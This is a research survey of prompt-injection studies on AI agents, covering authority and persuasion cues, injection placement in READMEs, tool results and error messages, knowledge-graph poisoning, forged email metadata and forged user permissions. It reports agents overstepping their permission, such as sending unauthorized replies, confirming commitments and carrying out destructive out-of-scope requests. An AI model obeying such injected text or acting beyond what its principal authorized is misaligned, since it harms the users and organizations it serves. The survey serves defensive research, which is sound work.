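In a pilot study reported in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), models were told about a partner's credentials, such as a PhD and 18 years of experience. The resulting 6% asymmetry in deference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Explicit statements about who had authority over whom had a clearer effect. The paper's explanation is that training teaches models to follow stated instructions, while a credential is just another piece of information about the partner.

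On medical questions, by contrast, Kumar and Chopra report in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) that wrong hints reduced models' accuracy more when the speaker had more professional authority. In one case, a model redefined a clinical sign specific to one disease so that the suggested answer would look correct. The directions for authority and medical knowledge were almost perpendicular in the models' hidden states, so the pressure to defer did not simply act along the knowledge direction.

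These findings are compatible if a credential matters mainly when it is relevant to the question. A physician's endorsement is relevant evidence about a diagnosis, but a partner's general experience may be only weak evidence about a particular answer. Researchers could test this by attaching the same physician's endorsement to medical and non-medical claims.

Models also respond to appeals to expertise and consensus when choosing between instructions. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, reports that models often ignore the instruction hierarchy, yet strongly obey social cues such as authority or consensus. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a test of such cues in which a single user message contains two incompatible recommendations, one attributed to a peer-reviewed *Nature* publication and the other to a personal blog. Another version sets a majority of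 surveyed experts against a minority.

Choosing *Nature* over the blog is a sensible way to settle a conflict within one user's message, but it becomes a weakness when an outsider supplies the attribution and the agent cannot check it.

### Official wording in a command

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) compares different wordings of an injected command in 20 office scenarios. The action, the attacker's target, and the command's placement in the first tool result stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini carried out the command in 25% of cases when it was worded plainly, 60% when it was styled as an urgent official notice, and 75% when it announced a new operating mode for the agent.

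These estimates are rough because each condition had only 20 attempts. Rashidi reports no statistically significant difference, but the tests compared each style only with the official wording. The comparison between official and plain wording gave p = 0.054. The widest gap was between the new operating mode, with 15 successes, and plain wording, with 5. The same test gives p ≈ 0.004 for those counts, so the data support an effect of wording on this model more strongly than Rashidi concludes.

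The official notices combined administrative labels with urgency and override language, so the 60% result can't be credited to an official tone alone or to any particular words. The official wording had a 0% attack success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because the model resisted and partly because it often finished without calling the tool that contained the injection.

### Reasons and conditions

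An instruction may seem more legitimate if it comes with a reason. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with AGENTS.md, a file where developers leave standing instructions for coding agents. They used 86 programming tasks from 10 code repositories and added one policy to the end of each repository's AGENTS.md. The policy required a marker comment under every Python function the agent added or changed.

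The policy had four versions: a direct instruction, the same instruction with a reason (an audit system uses the marker), a condition beginning with "if", and a prohibition. Each version ran three times per task. A session counted as compliant only if every relevant function had the comment.

| Agent software and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
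| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

These are legitimate instructions in a file that the agent is supposed to obey, so the differences show sensitivity to wording, not a security failure.

Giving a reason made no real difference to Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 percentage points, and raised gpt-oss-120b's by 14, so an explanation does not reliably increase compliance. Conditional phrasing did worse than a direct instruction in all three combinations where style had a significant effect, even though the condition was true whenever the direct instruction applied. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent may overlook a policy more easily if it first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition.

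The comparison used only one sentence per style, and the sentences differed in length, so the results may depend on the sentences chosen. They also can't show what a reason would add to an injected command. An outsider's email lacks the developer's authority that the AGENTS.md file has, and may need a reason to make up for it. Repeating the comparison with the same sentences inside a tool result would test this directly.

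### Persuasion on web pages

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, compared a wider range of cues. They gave agents 18 everyday tasks on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, LinkedIn and Amazon. On each site, they replaced text that an ordinary user could edit, such as a review or an event's location, with an injection containing a button or link. The attack succeeded if the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

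Each injection combined one of seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini with one of five techniques for manipulating language models. This produced 35 templates and 630 runs per model. The attack success rate was 13% for GPT-5, 17% for Llama 4 Maverick, 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 27% for GPT-OSS-120B, 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Maverick completed only 22% of the tasks even without an attack, so its low rate isn't clear evidence that it resists injections.

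Every principle appeared in 540 runs, so the published counts of successful attacks convert directly into rates:

| Principle | What the text appeals to | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Other people have taken this step | 31.9% |
| Consistency | The agent has done this before | 31.5% |
| Reciprocity | A favor in return | 24.8% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or access | 24.1% |
| Authority | An official notice or legal requirement | 24.1% |
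| Liking | Friendliness and thanks | 20.9% |
| Unity | A shared group or goal | 18.3% |

Authority ranked in the middle of the persuasion principles overall, but it was the most successful one against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5 was most vulnerable to social proof and consistency. The benchmark compares the principles with one another, but it has no version without persuasion, so it can't measure how much any of them adds to a plain request.

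Whether the control was a button or a link had a larger effect than the choice of principle. In a paired test on the mail site, three models followed buttons in 46–66% of runs and links in only 6–9%. Coherence with the task, which is separate from authority, also mattered. When Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the wording to mention what the user had asked for, average attack success rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task.

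The agents' written reasoning suggests how some of the attacks worked. While collecting restaurant reviews, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a supposed administrative policy in their place. It reasoned that it had to accept the terms to see the rest, so it clicked. DeepSeek-R1 saw a button with a note about viewing an email's content and concluded that clicking it would reveal the email. Both agents treated the injected text as part of how the website worked, so following it seemed necessary to finish the task.

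On a related task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 told the user that an injection worded as a helpful shortcut was suspicious. Korgul and colleagues infer that safety training may prepare models better for friendly manipulation than for institutional language. The overall results make this less certain, because friendly wording with an override command was among the most successful combinations against the same model.

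The traces are selected examples, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out what caused its choice. GPT-5 clicked one injected button without giving any reasoning. In two runs with the same injection, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a link "as instructed by the page" in the first and dismissed it as a distraction in the second, so a single trace is weak evidence of how reliably a cue works.

### Why crude override commands often fail

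The best-known form of injection, which tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, now often fails. It worked in 3–9% of attempts in tests by Lee and colleagues. In TRAP, it was the weakest of five manipulation techniques, succeeding in 14.6% of attempts, compared with 30.7% for the strongest. It may fail because the model judges where the command came from (role perception) or because it recognizes a familiar phrase (attack memorization).

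Messages that falsely claimed to be from the user succeeded in 20–42% of attempts on the same four models. If these agents reliably judged origin, the claim should have made little difference, because the text still arrived in a tool result. Recognition of override phrases can't explain all the results either. Bare requests, which contained no such phrase, failed about as often as messages with one, perhaps because the requests had no apparent connection with the user or the task.

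Models trained to resist injection provide more direct evidence of phrase recognition. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 and Mistral after training with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that use labeled examples of attacks. Inserting a single word common in attacks, such as "override", into harmless prompts raised false refusals by up to 50%, while inserting unrelated technical terms of similar length did not.

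Another test put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. After StruQ training, Llama 3 refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6%. Before the training, the rates were 4.0% and 0.5%. The training examples often placed attacks late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to reject text there. This is the reverse of trusting text for its form, since the model rejects text for its wording or position without establishing who wrote it.

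The finding applies to two older open-weight model families and specific training methods, so it doesn't show that newer commercial models resist override commands for the same reason. Still, when a well-known command fails, that is weak evidence that the model judges where text comes from, because the command would also fail if the model had only learned to reject its wording.

An experiment could test whether a model rejects injected instructions because of their origin or because they contain a familiar override phrase. It would put the same harmless instruction in the user's message and in a tool result, with and without such a phrase. A model that relies on origin would follow both versions from the user and neither from the tool. A model that relies on phrasing would reject the version with the phrase even from the user, and would remain vulnerable to the version without it in the tool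 result.

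## Trust that depends on where the text appears

An attacker can often choose where the agent will find an injected message. The same refund request could arrive in an email, a comment on a shared document or the memo line of a bank transfer, and the agent may treat it differently in each place. Location can help the agent tell instructions from records, since people keep them in different places, but it is weak evidence of who wrote a text when many people can write there.

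### One instruction in 36 places

Guo and colleagues measured this effect on 30 long tasks, ten each in coding, office tool use and daily workflow. The tasks included 36 *surfaces*, or places where an agent reads text, such as a README file, a hotel review or a Slack message. They wrote 24 malicious goals and put each into the same fixed message. They varied only the surface and whether the message appeared at its start, middle or end. Scripts checked whether each attack had worked, and the success rates are conditional.

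One goal in the coding tasks was to list every file in the project and save the list for someone to collect later. GPT-5.4 did this in 86% of runs when the instruction was in the README, and in 30% when it was in a data file. The table shows this goal and three others. The top two rows are included for reference and show places an outsider normally can't reach.

| Where GPT-5.4 read the instruction | List all files | Add an unsafe database query | Copy the system's account file | Write a biased selection function |
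|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description of a tool | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |

Placing an instruction in a README makes agents more likely to follow it, but only for some actions. The first two goals account for nearly all of the 2.6-fold average difference between documentation files and other files. For the biased function, code files were the most effective of the four. Agents carried out the remaining three goals, which included deleting the account file, in at most 2% of runs, whichever file contained the instruction.

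The location of the files also varied with their type. The README and TODO files were at the top level of the project, while the code and data files were in the folders of individual subtasks. The user's request also began by asking the agent to list the files and skim any documentation to understand the context, which gave the agent a reason to take the README seriously before it read the injection. Repeating the test without that opening instruction would show how much of the 56-point gap the instruction explains.

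The effect also appeared outside coding. In the office tasks, GPT-4o followed 55–64% of injected instructions on web pages and in reviews, compared with 19–36% of those in emails. Guo and colleagues then ranked the surfaces by their success rates on one set of tasks and used the ranking to decide where to place the same message in new tasks. These attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 77.1% of the time, compared with 38.8% when the surface was chosen at random. GPT-5.4 did no better overall than the ranking when asked to choose the surfaces, so a capable model can't reliably predict which surfaces an agent will trust.

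### Differences between agents

The overall conditional rates varied widely from one model to another:

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Office tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
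| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 43.6% |

The models also differed in which places they trusted most. In the office tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro was more vulnerable to text injected in shared documents and calendar entries, while GPT-4o was more vulnerable to text injected in web pages, local files and reviews. An attacker who has studied only one agent may therefore put the text in a less effective place when attacking another.

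For models with attack success rates near zero, the test can't show whether location matters, because there are too few successes to compare. Their low rates also apply only to this message. Guo and colleagues trained another model to write injections against GPT-4o, then tried those injections on GPT-5.4 in the office tasks. The injections succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases, while three standard messages in the same places never succeeded.

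### Ignoring an injection and refusing it

An attack can fail because the agent rejects the instruction, ignores it and carries on with its task, or tries to follow it and fails. Guo and colleagues counted these cases separately in the office tasks. In failed attacks where GPT-4o had read the injection, it ignored the text in 81.3% of cases, explicitly rejected it in 0.7%, and tried but failed to carry out the instruction in the other 18.0%. GPT-5.4 ignored the text in 66.8% of such cases and rejected it in 33.2%.

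Refusals were also rare in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark that tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks. No model refused in more than 1.0% of attacked runs, although the average attack success rate was 19.6%. GPT-5.4 refused in 0.2% of attacked runs. This 0.2% isn't directly comparable with the 33.2%, which is a share of failed attacks and counts any case in which the agent flagged the injection.

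Ignoring an instruction is weaker evidence of security than rejecting it. An agent may ignore an instruction because it is unrelated to the task, and could still follow one that seems relevant. In the INFUSE results, GPT-5 often treated injected instructions in files and tool outputs as necessary steps in the user's task and carried them out along with the requested work. The attacks succeeded in 26.3% of its runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of them, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have found nothing wrong.

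### Position within a file and order of reading

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the message was most effective at the end of a surface. Moving it there from the start raised the conditional rate from 39.5% to 51.2% in the office tasks and from 2.3% to 5.7% in the workflow tasks. In the coding tasks, the difference was negligible (12.6% at the start and 13.0% at the end). The researchers suggest a recency effect, since text at the end of a tool result is closest to the agent's next action.

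Rashidi varied which tool result in a task carried the injection, from the first to the fifth, across 20 office scenarios and ran GPT-4o-mini once on each combination. The overall success rate fell steeply as the injection moved later, but mostly because the agent finished before it reached the later results.

| Tool result with the injection | Runs that got that far | Runs that followed the injection | Overall success rate |
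|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Every scenario needed only three tools, so the agent reached a fourth or fifth result only if it made extra calls.

The conditional rate also fell, from 67% for the first result to 57% for the second and 29% for the third. Rashidi proposes that ordinary tool results build a picture of the task, which makes a later injection look out of place. But the numbers are too small to establish a decline. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.18 for the difference between the first result (12 of 18) and the third (2 of 7). Injections at different depths also came through different tools, and only the longer tasks reached the later results.

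Guo and colleagues tested reading order more directly. They had GPT-5.4 read the four surfaces of one workflow task in all 24 possible orders, across 1,440 runs. The conditional rate was 6.8% when the agent read the injected surface first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it read that surface second, third and fourth, with overlapping confidence intervals. This is evidence against a large effect of depth, though only for one task and a model that seldom followed the message. It doesn't rule out the recency effect within a surface, because an agent can act immediately after any tool result, when the end of that result is the last thing it has read.

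### False records from a trusted tool

A tool can also mislead an agent with false data that contains no instruction. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz et al., 2026) tested this with a knowledge graph, a database of the functions and packages in a company's software and the links between them. The real graph had about 42 million entries. Agents queried it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The attacker needs permission to change the graph. Any logged-in MCP session had that permission in the system examined, but this is still much more access than a stranger needs to send an email.

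In the main scenario, the researchers added three entries that described a path from a user's request to a database. One entry was for a nonexistent function that supposedly cleaned the user's input to prevent SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. Before the change, the agent reported that it couldn't confirm any protection. Afterwards, it followed the path through the graph and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

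For the main comparison, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave nine models a tool that returned these false entries and asked whether the software was protected against SQL injection. They ran 30 trials per model. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false entries in the other 269. Six of those acceptances were answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that added caveats; if they are not counted as acceptances, that model's rate was 80%. A repeat with a live graph gave matching results. In another scenario, the models accepted an invented newer version of a software package in all 270 trials.

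The form of the question had a large effect. In the main test, the model had to use the graph and answer yes or no. When the task was instead a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models hedged more when they didn't have to reach a verdict. The 269 acceptances therefore show what models conclude when a user tells them to consult one source and answer briefly, which is only one common way to use an agent.

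The models did judge the content they received. When the false entries presented obviously insecure code as the company's established practice, the models accepted it in only 0–20% of trials. They recognized the code as bad without needing to doubt its source.

### How good a forgery must be

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also varied the quality of the false entries, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared entries that arrived through the tool with the same kind of data pasted into the prompt.

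| Quality of the false entries | Accepted through the tool | Accepted when pasted |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: suspicious function names | 0% | 0% |
| Basic: plausible names, but errors such as a wrong file extension | 15–32% | 0% |
| Competent: the company's naming style and a reference to a security standard | 100% | 100% for Claude, 0% for the others |
| Expert: also cites code reviews, security tests and audits | 100% | 100% |

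A suspicious name was enough for all three models to reject the data, even when it came from the trusted tool. The models seem to have accepted less convincing forgeries from the tool, so their trust depended on both location and surface form. Since each level changed several details at once, the results don't show whether the naming style or the security reference mattered more.

### The same data through a tool and in the prompt

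GPT-5.1 accepted the competent forgery in none of 30 trials when the researchers pasted the data into the prompt, but in all 30 when the data came through a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted it almost every time in both conditions. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute GPT-5.1's reversal solely to how the data reached the model, and warn that tests with pasted data can make an agent look safer than it is.

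The warning is sound, but the explanation is less certain because the prompts also differed. The pasted version contained a one-line summary of the path, while the tool version included an instruction to consult the graph and returned structured data with security annotations. GPT-5.1 was also sensitive to small changes. In another test with pasted data, it accepted the false entries in 100% of trials when the function names began with a label marking them as a security test, and in 0% without the label. The label should have made the entries less believable, so the 0% may reflect the details of one prompt more than a general distrust of pasted data.

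A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, comes closer to separating the causes. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues varied four things on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- the role of the message that carried the data, either tool or user;
- the format, either JSON or plain text;
- whether the data came with schema metadata, a description of its structure;
- the system prompt, either generic or written for an agent.

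Each of the 16 combinations had ten trials. Claude always accepted the false data when it came in a user message or as JSON in the tool role. Acceptance fell below 100% only when the data came as plain text in the tool role. Without schema metadata, Claude accepted it 70% of the time under the agent system prompt and 90% under the other system prompt. With schema metadata, the rates were 40% and 100%.

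The tool role couldn't raise this model's trust, because acceptance was already at 100% in the user role. It lowered trust when the data didn't look like normal tool output, perhaps because Claude expected structured results from a tool. The researchers report that the interaction between role and format explains 62.9% of the variance, but their published acceptance rates give 15.7%. They didn't run the experiment on GPT-5.1, so the cause of its reversal remains unknown.

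The software around the model can also affect whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded in a simple harness with a single command-line tool, this time running the same models in Claude Code or Codex, which offer several structured tools. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second attempt in the original harness too, so this comparison overstates the effect of changing the harness.

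### Error messages

An agent often learns what to do next from an error message. If the message reports that a date has the wrong format, for example, the agent corrects the date and calls the tool again. Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, hypothesize that this gives error messages an "implicit authority", because the agent focuses on fixing the problem and pays less attention to whether an instruction in the message is safe.

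Researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder with a program that repeatedly changed the wording and structure of injections. Injections in error messages succeeded three times as often as standard indirect injections, and their success rate reached 100% in some controlled tests. For every model, injections worked best when the instruction was placed between parts of an otherwise normal error message.

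This fits the hypothesis, but higher success rates alone don't show that models switch to a different way of reasoning. An instruction inside an error message may also look relevant because the agent can't continue without fixing something. An experiment could separate these explanations by putting the same instruction in an error that stops the task and in a warning that doesn't. If agents follow the instruction because of the error format itself, both versions should succeed about equally often.

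### Forged metadata

Tool results often mix data from the tool with text from an outsider. When an email tool returns a message, the mail service fills in the sender's address and the sender writes the body. The agent needs the address to decide how much to trust the body, but it receives both as one stream of text.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this boundary. The outsider writes part of the email body to look like the start of another email from a different sender. Ordinary software separates the fields by fixed rules, so it still finds one email with a long body. A language model infers the structure from patterns and may read the text as two emails. In the refund case, the second would appear to come from the department head.

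Choi and colleagues define the attack by comparing it with instruction injection. Let I be the instructions, D_T the trusted data supplied by the tool, D_U the data an outsider can control and D_A the attacker's text. The sign ∥ means that one text is added to another, and ≈ means that the model's output is almost the same. In a successful instruction injection,

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

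so the model behaves as if the attacker's text belonged to the instructions. In *agent data injection*,

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U))

so it behaves as if the attacker's text belonged to the trusted data. The left-hand side is the same in both, because in each case the attacker can write only in the untrusted part.

Across six models, these attacks succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of attempts with JSON data and 33.3–100.0% with data describing the elements of a web page. The forged punctuation didn't have to match the real format exactly. Models still treated it as a boundary after the tool had altered it so that ordinary software wouldn't.

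The earlier paper *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) used "data injection" more broadly, for any malicious data that influences an agent without an explicit instruction. Its examples include false information in a news article that the agent copies into an email. Choi and colleagues reserve their term for data disguised as something the tool itself supplied.

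The instruction hierarchy does not fully protect against forged metadata, because an agent can correctly recognize the whole result as tool output and still be wrong about who wrote which part of it. In tests with several agent defenses, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while agent data injection, which forges metadata, succeeded in up to 50.0%. The defenses separated instructions from data, so they could miss a false sender's name, which is data.

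It also shows that a sender field is not reliable evidence of who sent a message if the model has to find that field in text that an outsider can imitate. Even if the mail service records the sender correctly, as Choi and colleagues assume, the agent can still read a different name.

### When trust in a location is reasonable

Trusting text because of where it appears is not a fault in itself. README files normally contain instructions, such as how to install a program or run its tests, and a coding agent that treated them only as data would do its job badly. Tools are also usually right, and an agent that doubted every database query would get little done. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues didn't test human analysts, who might well have accepted the same false entries.

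An agent can reasonably follow a README within the limits of what a README is for. GPT-5.4 appears to have applied a limit like this. It copied the system's account file every time the request was in the user's message, but only 17% of the time when the request was in the README. The action was the same in both cases, so its danger alone can't explain the difference. The limit was still too loose, because installing or testing a program doesn't require the agent to save a file list for a stranger or add an unsafe database query.

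GPT-4o's behavior is harder to defend, because it was most likely to follow instructions on web pages and in reviews, where almost anyone can write and readers expect information or opinions. Agents may trust a README because instructions in READMEs have been useful before, but that doesn't justify following instructions in a restaurant review.

An agent can conclude too much from a database record. When a user asks what the graph contains, the agent should answer from the graph. It goes wrong if it turns "the graph lists a function that cleans the input" into "the software is safe", especially when other evidence is missing. In one follow-up test, the agent also searched the company's work records and found no trace of the function. It kept its conclusion, explaining that not all code changes appear in those records. That explanation is plausible, but the missing record was a reason to check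 the source code. Models became much more skeptical when the researchers gave them a tool that checked it.

The experiments don't show whether agents trust locations because they lack better evidence of who wrote an instruction. Guo and colleagues varied where the instruction appeared but didn't give the agent a verified record of its author. A further experiment could keep the instruction in the README and have the harness report either a project maintainer or an unknown contributor as its author, through a channel that the file's text can't imitate. If compliance depended on the reported author, the agent would have been using location in place of missing information about authorship. If compliance stayed high for the unknown contributor, better records alone wouldn't solve the problem.

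## Instructions that fit the user's task

To an agent working through refund requests, a stranger's email looks like the next item of work, however it is worded. An attacker can make an instruction fit the task by presenting the action as a step in the task, a condition for finishing it, or something the right person has already approved.

An agent can't avoid the problem by taking every action from the user's request, because many requests leave the actions open. *ARGUS* (2026), which proposes a defense for such tasks, calls a task *context-dependent* if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads along the way:

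a_t = π(q, C_t)

Here q is the user's request, C_t is the relevant material the agent has read by step t, and π is the rule that determines the correct action a_t from both. The clerk never listed the refunds to pay, so the agent has to find them in the inbox. Anyone who can email that inbox can write part of C_t and change the agent's next action without contradicting the clerk.

### Contextual integrity and the refund email

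Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyze this weakness with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on the norms of each setting. For example, a patient's test results may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The theory uses five parameters to describe each flow of information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend these parameters from disclosures to actions by treating an action as a flow from the person who requests it, through the agent, to whoever it affects.

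| Parameter | Question for the agent | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The stranger, who may be posing as an employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company, which would lose the money |
| Information type | What action or transfer does the request involve? | A payment |
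| Transmission principle | Under what authority may it happen? | The clerk's delegation and the department head's approval |

The stranger's false claim of approval misleads the agent about the transmission principle. If the claim were true, the payment would be appropriate. Similarly, a forged system label misidentifies the sender, and the writer of a command to ignore earlier instructions claims authority they don't have.

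An agent that gets all five values right must still judge whether the action is legitimate, such as whether it serves the user and treats other people fairly. An attacker can influence this judgment by arguing, for example, that the user will lose a client if nobody replies today.

The scheme organizes known attacks well, but that is weak evidence that it explains them, because almost any deception can be described as a false value for one of five broad parameters. The scheme also doesn't supply the norms for judging what is appropriate, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about these and that they vary between organizations and cultures. Their experiments are a better test of whether agents misjudge context.

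### Emails that differ in one clause

For the main experiment, they built 4,200 pairs of emails to an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair had the same business text except for one clause. In the authority-asserting version, the sender claimed that the assistant already had permission to act, for example under a company policy. In the neutral version, the sender made an ordinary request or remarked that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used typical injection vocabulary.

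The researchers tested each email under two user requests. The restrictive request authorized only reading, such as summarizing the inbox, so the assistant should never have sent a reply. The permissive request authorized replies. The table shows how often each model replied.

| Model | Restrictive, neutral | Restrictive, authority | Permissive, neutral | Permissive, authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
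| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the sender claimed permission, LLaMA's rate of unauthorized replies rose by only 4.2 percentage points. The larger problem is that the model replied about half the time when the user had asked it only to read and the sender had claimed no permission. The user's request did affect its behavior, since a permissive request raised the reply rate by 44 to 48 points, but the model often failed to treat a request for a summary as a limit on what it could do.

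The neutral emails also had some influence, however. The researchers mentioned the assistant or an automated reply in both versions so that this wording could not reveal which was which. The 4.2 points therefore measure what a claim of permission adds to an email that may already invite a reply. A third version that never mentioned the assistant would show how much of the 49.8% came from the invitation.

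SecAlign-70B is a version of the same LLaMA model trained to resist prompt injection, yet it sent more unauthorized replies than the original. It was also less sensitive to what the user had authorized, since the permissive request raised its rate by only 12 to 15 points. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training targeted recognizable attack patterns, or assumed that an agent should never act on outside content. That assumption would conflict with their system prompt, which allowed the assistant to act when appropriate. The experiment did not test either suggestion, and neither clearly explains why SecAlign-70B sent more unauthorized replies.

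Neither model sent any emails when tested on 4,300 injections from LLMail-Inject, which were more obvious. The researchers had also asked the models to warn the user about suspicious content. LLaMA flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. On this set, the training seems to have made the model less likely to report an attack, and it couldn't make the model less likely to obey one because the original model already obeyed none.

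Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the 8,400 emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that Meta built to detect injections. The classifiers had to separate the authority-asserting emails from the neutral ones, and their AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. They scored poorly partly because whether a reply is appropriate depends on the user's request, which they did not receive. A classifier that learned to flag every claim of prior permission would also flag the genuine ones.

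### Forging the user's permission

Plain claims of permission hardly worked on a stronger model. In a sample of 150 scenarios with restrictive requests, the original emails made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply in only one (0.67%). The researchers then built a red-team loop. A second copy of Sonnet 4.6 wrote an email, a judge model identified which contextual parameter the target had misread, and the attacker used this feedback to revise its email. With three independent series of up to 15 emails per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

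Content explains only part of the gap between 0.67% and 96.7%, since the attacker also had up to 45 attempts per scenario and knew the target's system prompt. But its first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so repeated attempts don't explain the whole gap either.

The most common strategy was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it below the sender's own text. When a sender merely claimed that the assistant had permission, Sonnet 4.6 warned the user that this was an unverified statement by a third party. But the agent treated the same permission as the user's own instruction if it appeared in a forged message from the user.

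The wording of the permission also had to match the action. In one run, the invented message covered only standard HR matters, and the agent declined to send a formal confirmation for an audit. After the attacker rewrote the message to cover such confirmations and added that other departments had already replied, the agent sent the confirmation. The agent checked whether the permission covered the action without establishing that the permission was real.

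The best of these emails also worked on other models without further changes. They succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

In a variant of the loop, the attacking model was not allowed to invent permissions and could only use arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause. This variant rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 but reached a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this figure as exploratory because the attacking model sometimes broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed.

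One of the successful runs did follow the rule. A conference organizer wrote that the user was busy and that the program depended on a confirmation. The organizer supplied the reply text and described sending it as a routine job for an assistant. The user had asked only for a summary of messages about conferences, but the agent confirmed the speaking engagement. The organizer had not hidden their identity or claimed any permission.

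### Misjudged permission without an attacker

Agents can go beyond what a user has permitted even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user lets the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the same colleague later asks for something outside that permission. In some versions, the agent first handles one to ten legitimate requests.

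| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests with or without history, so a longer conversation did not simply make them less likely to act. They seem to have learned from the earlier requests what the user meant to permit. An attacker who can shape those early requests could therefore lead the agent to treat more actions as permitted.

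Some of the failures depend on how the researchers interpreted the user's permission. In one conversation, the user says the agent may make or update tasks when a colleague asks, and the colleague later asks it to mark a task as high priority. The researchers count this as out of scope, but a reasonable assistant could call it an update, so such cases may inflate the error rates. There is less room for doubt about the 129 of 300 requests that involved destroying something, impersonating someone or leaking data.

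A separate test put an authorized and an unauthorized request in the same email. In 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded a message from an outside contact and asked the agent to do two things. One was an internal job, such as updating a tracker, that the agent's principal (the person it worked for) had authorized. The other, which the principal had not approved, was to write to the outside contact, for instance to confirm a commitment to a vendor.

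The agent wrote to the outsider in 65 of the 100 scenarios when it ran on GPT-5.2, compared with 34 on GPT-5.4 and 6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers conclude that the agents extended permission for the internal job to the other request. When the principal added that external messages needed their approval, the rates dropped to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Much of the failure therefore came from leaving that limit unstated, since the agents had to infer it and often assumed too broad a permission.

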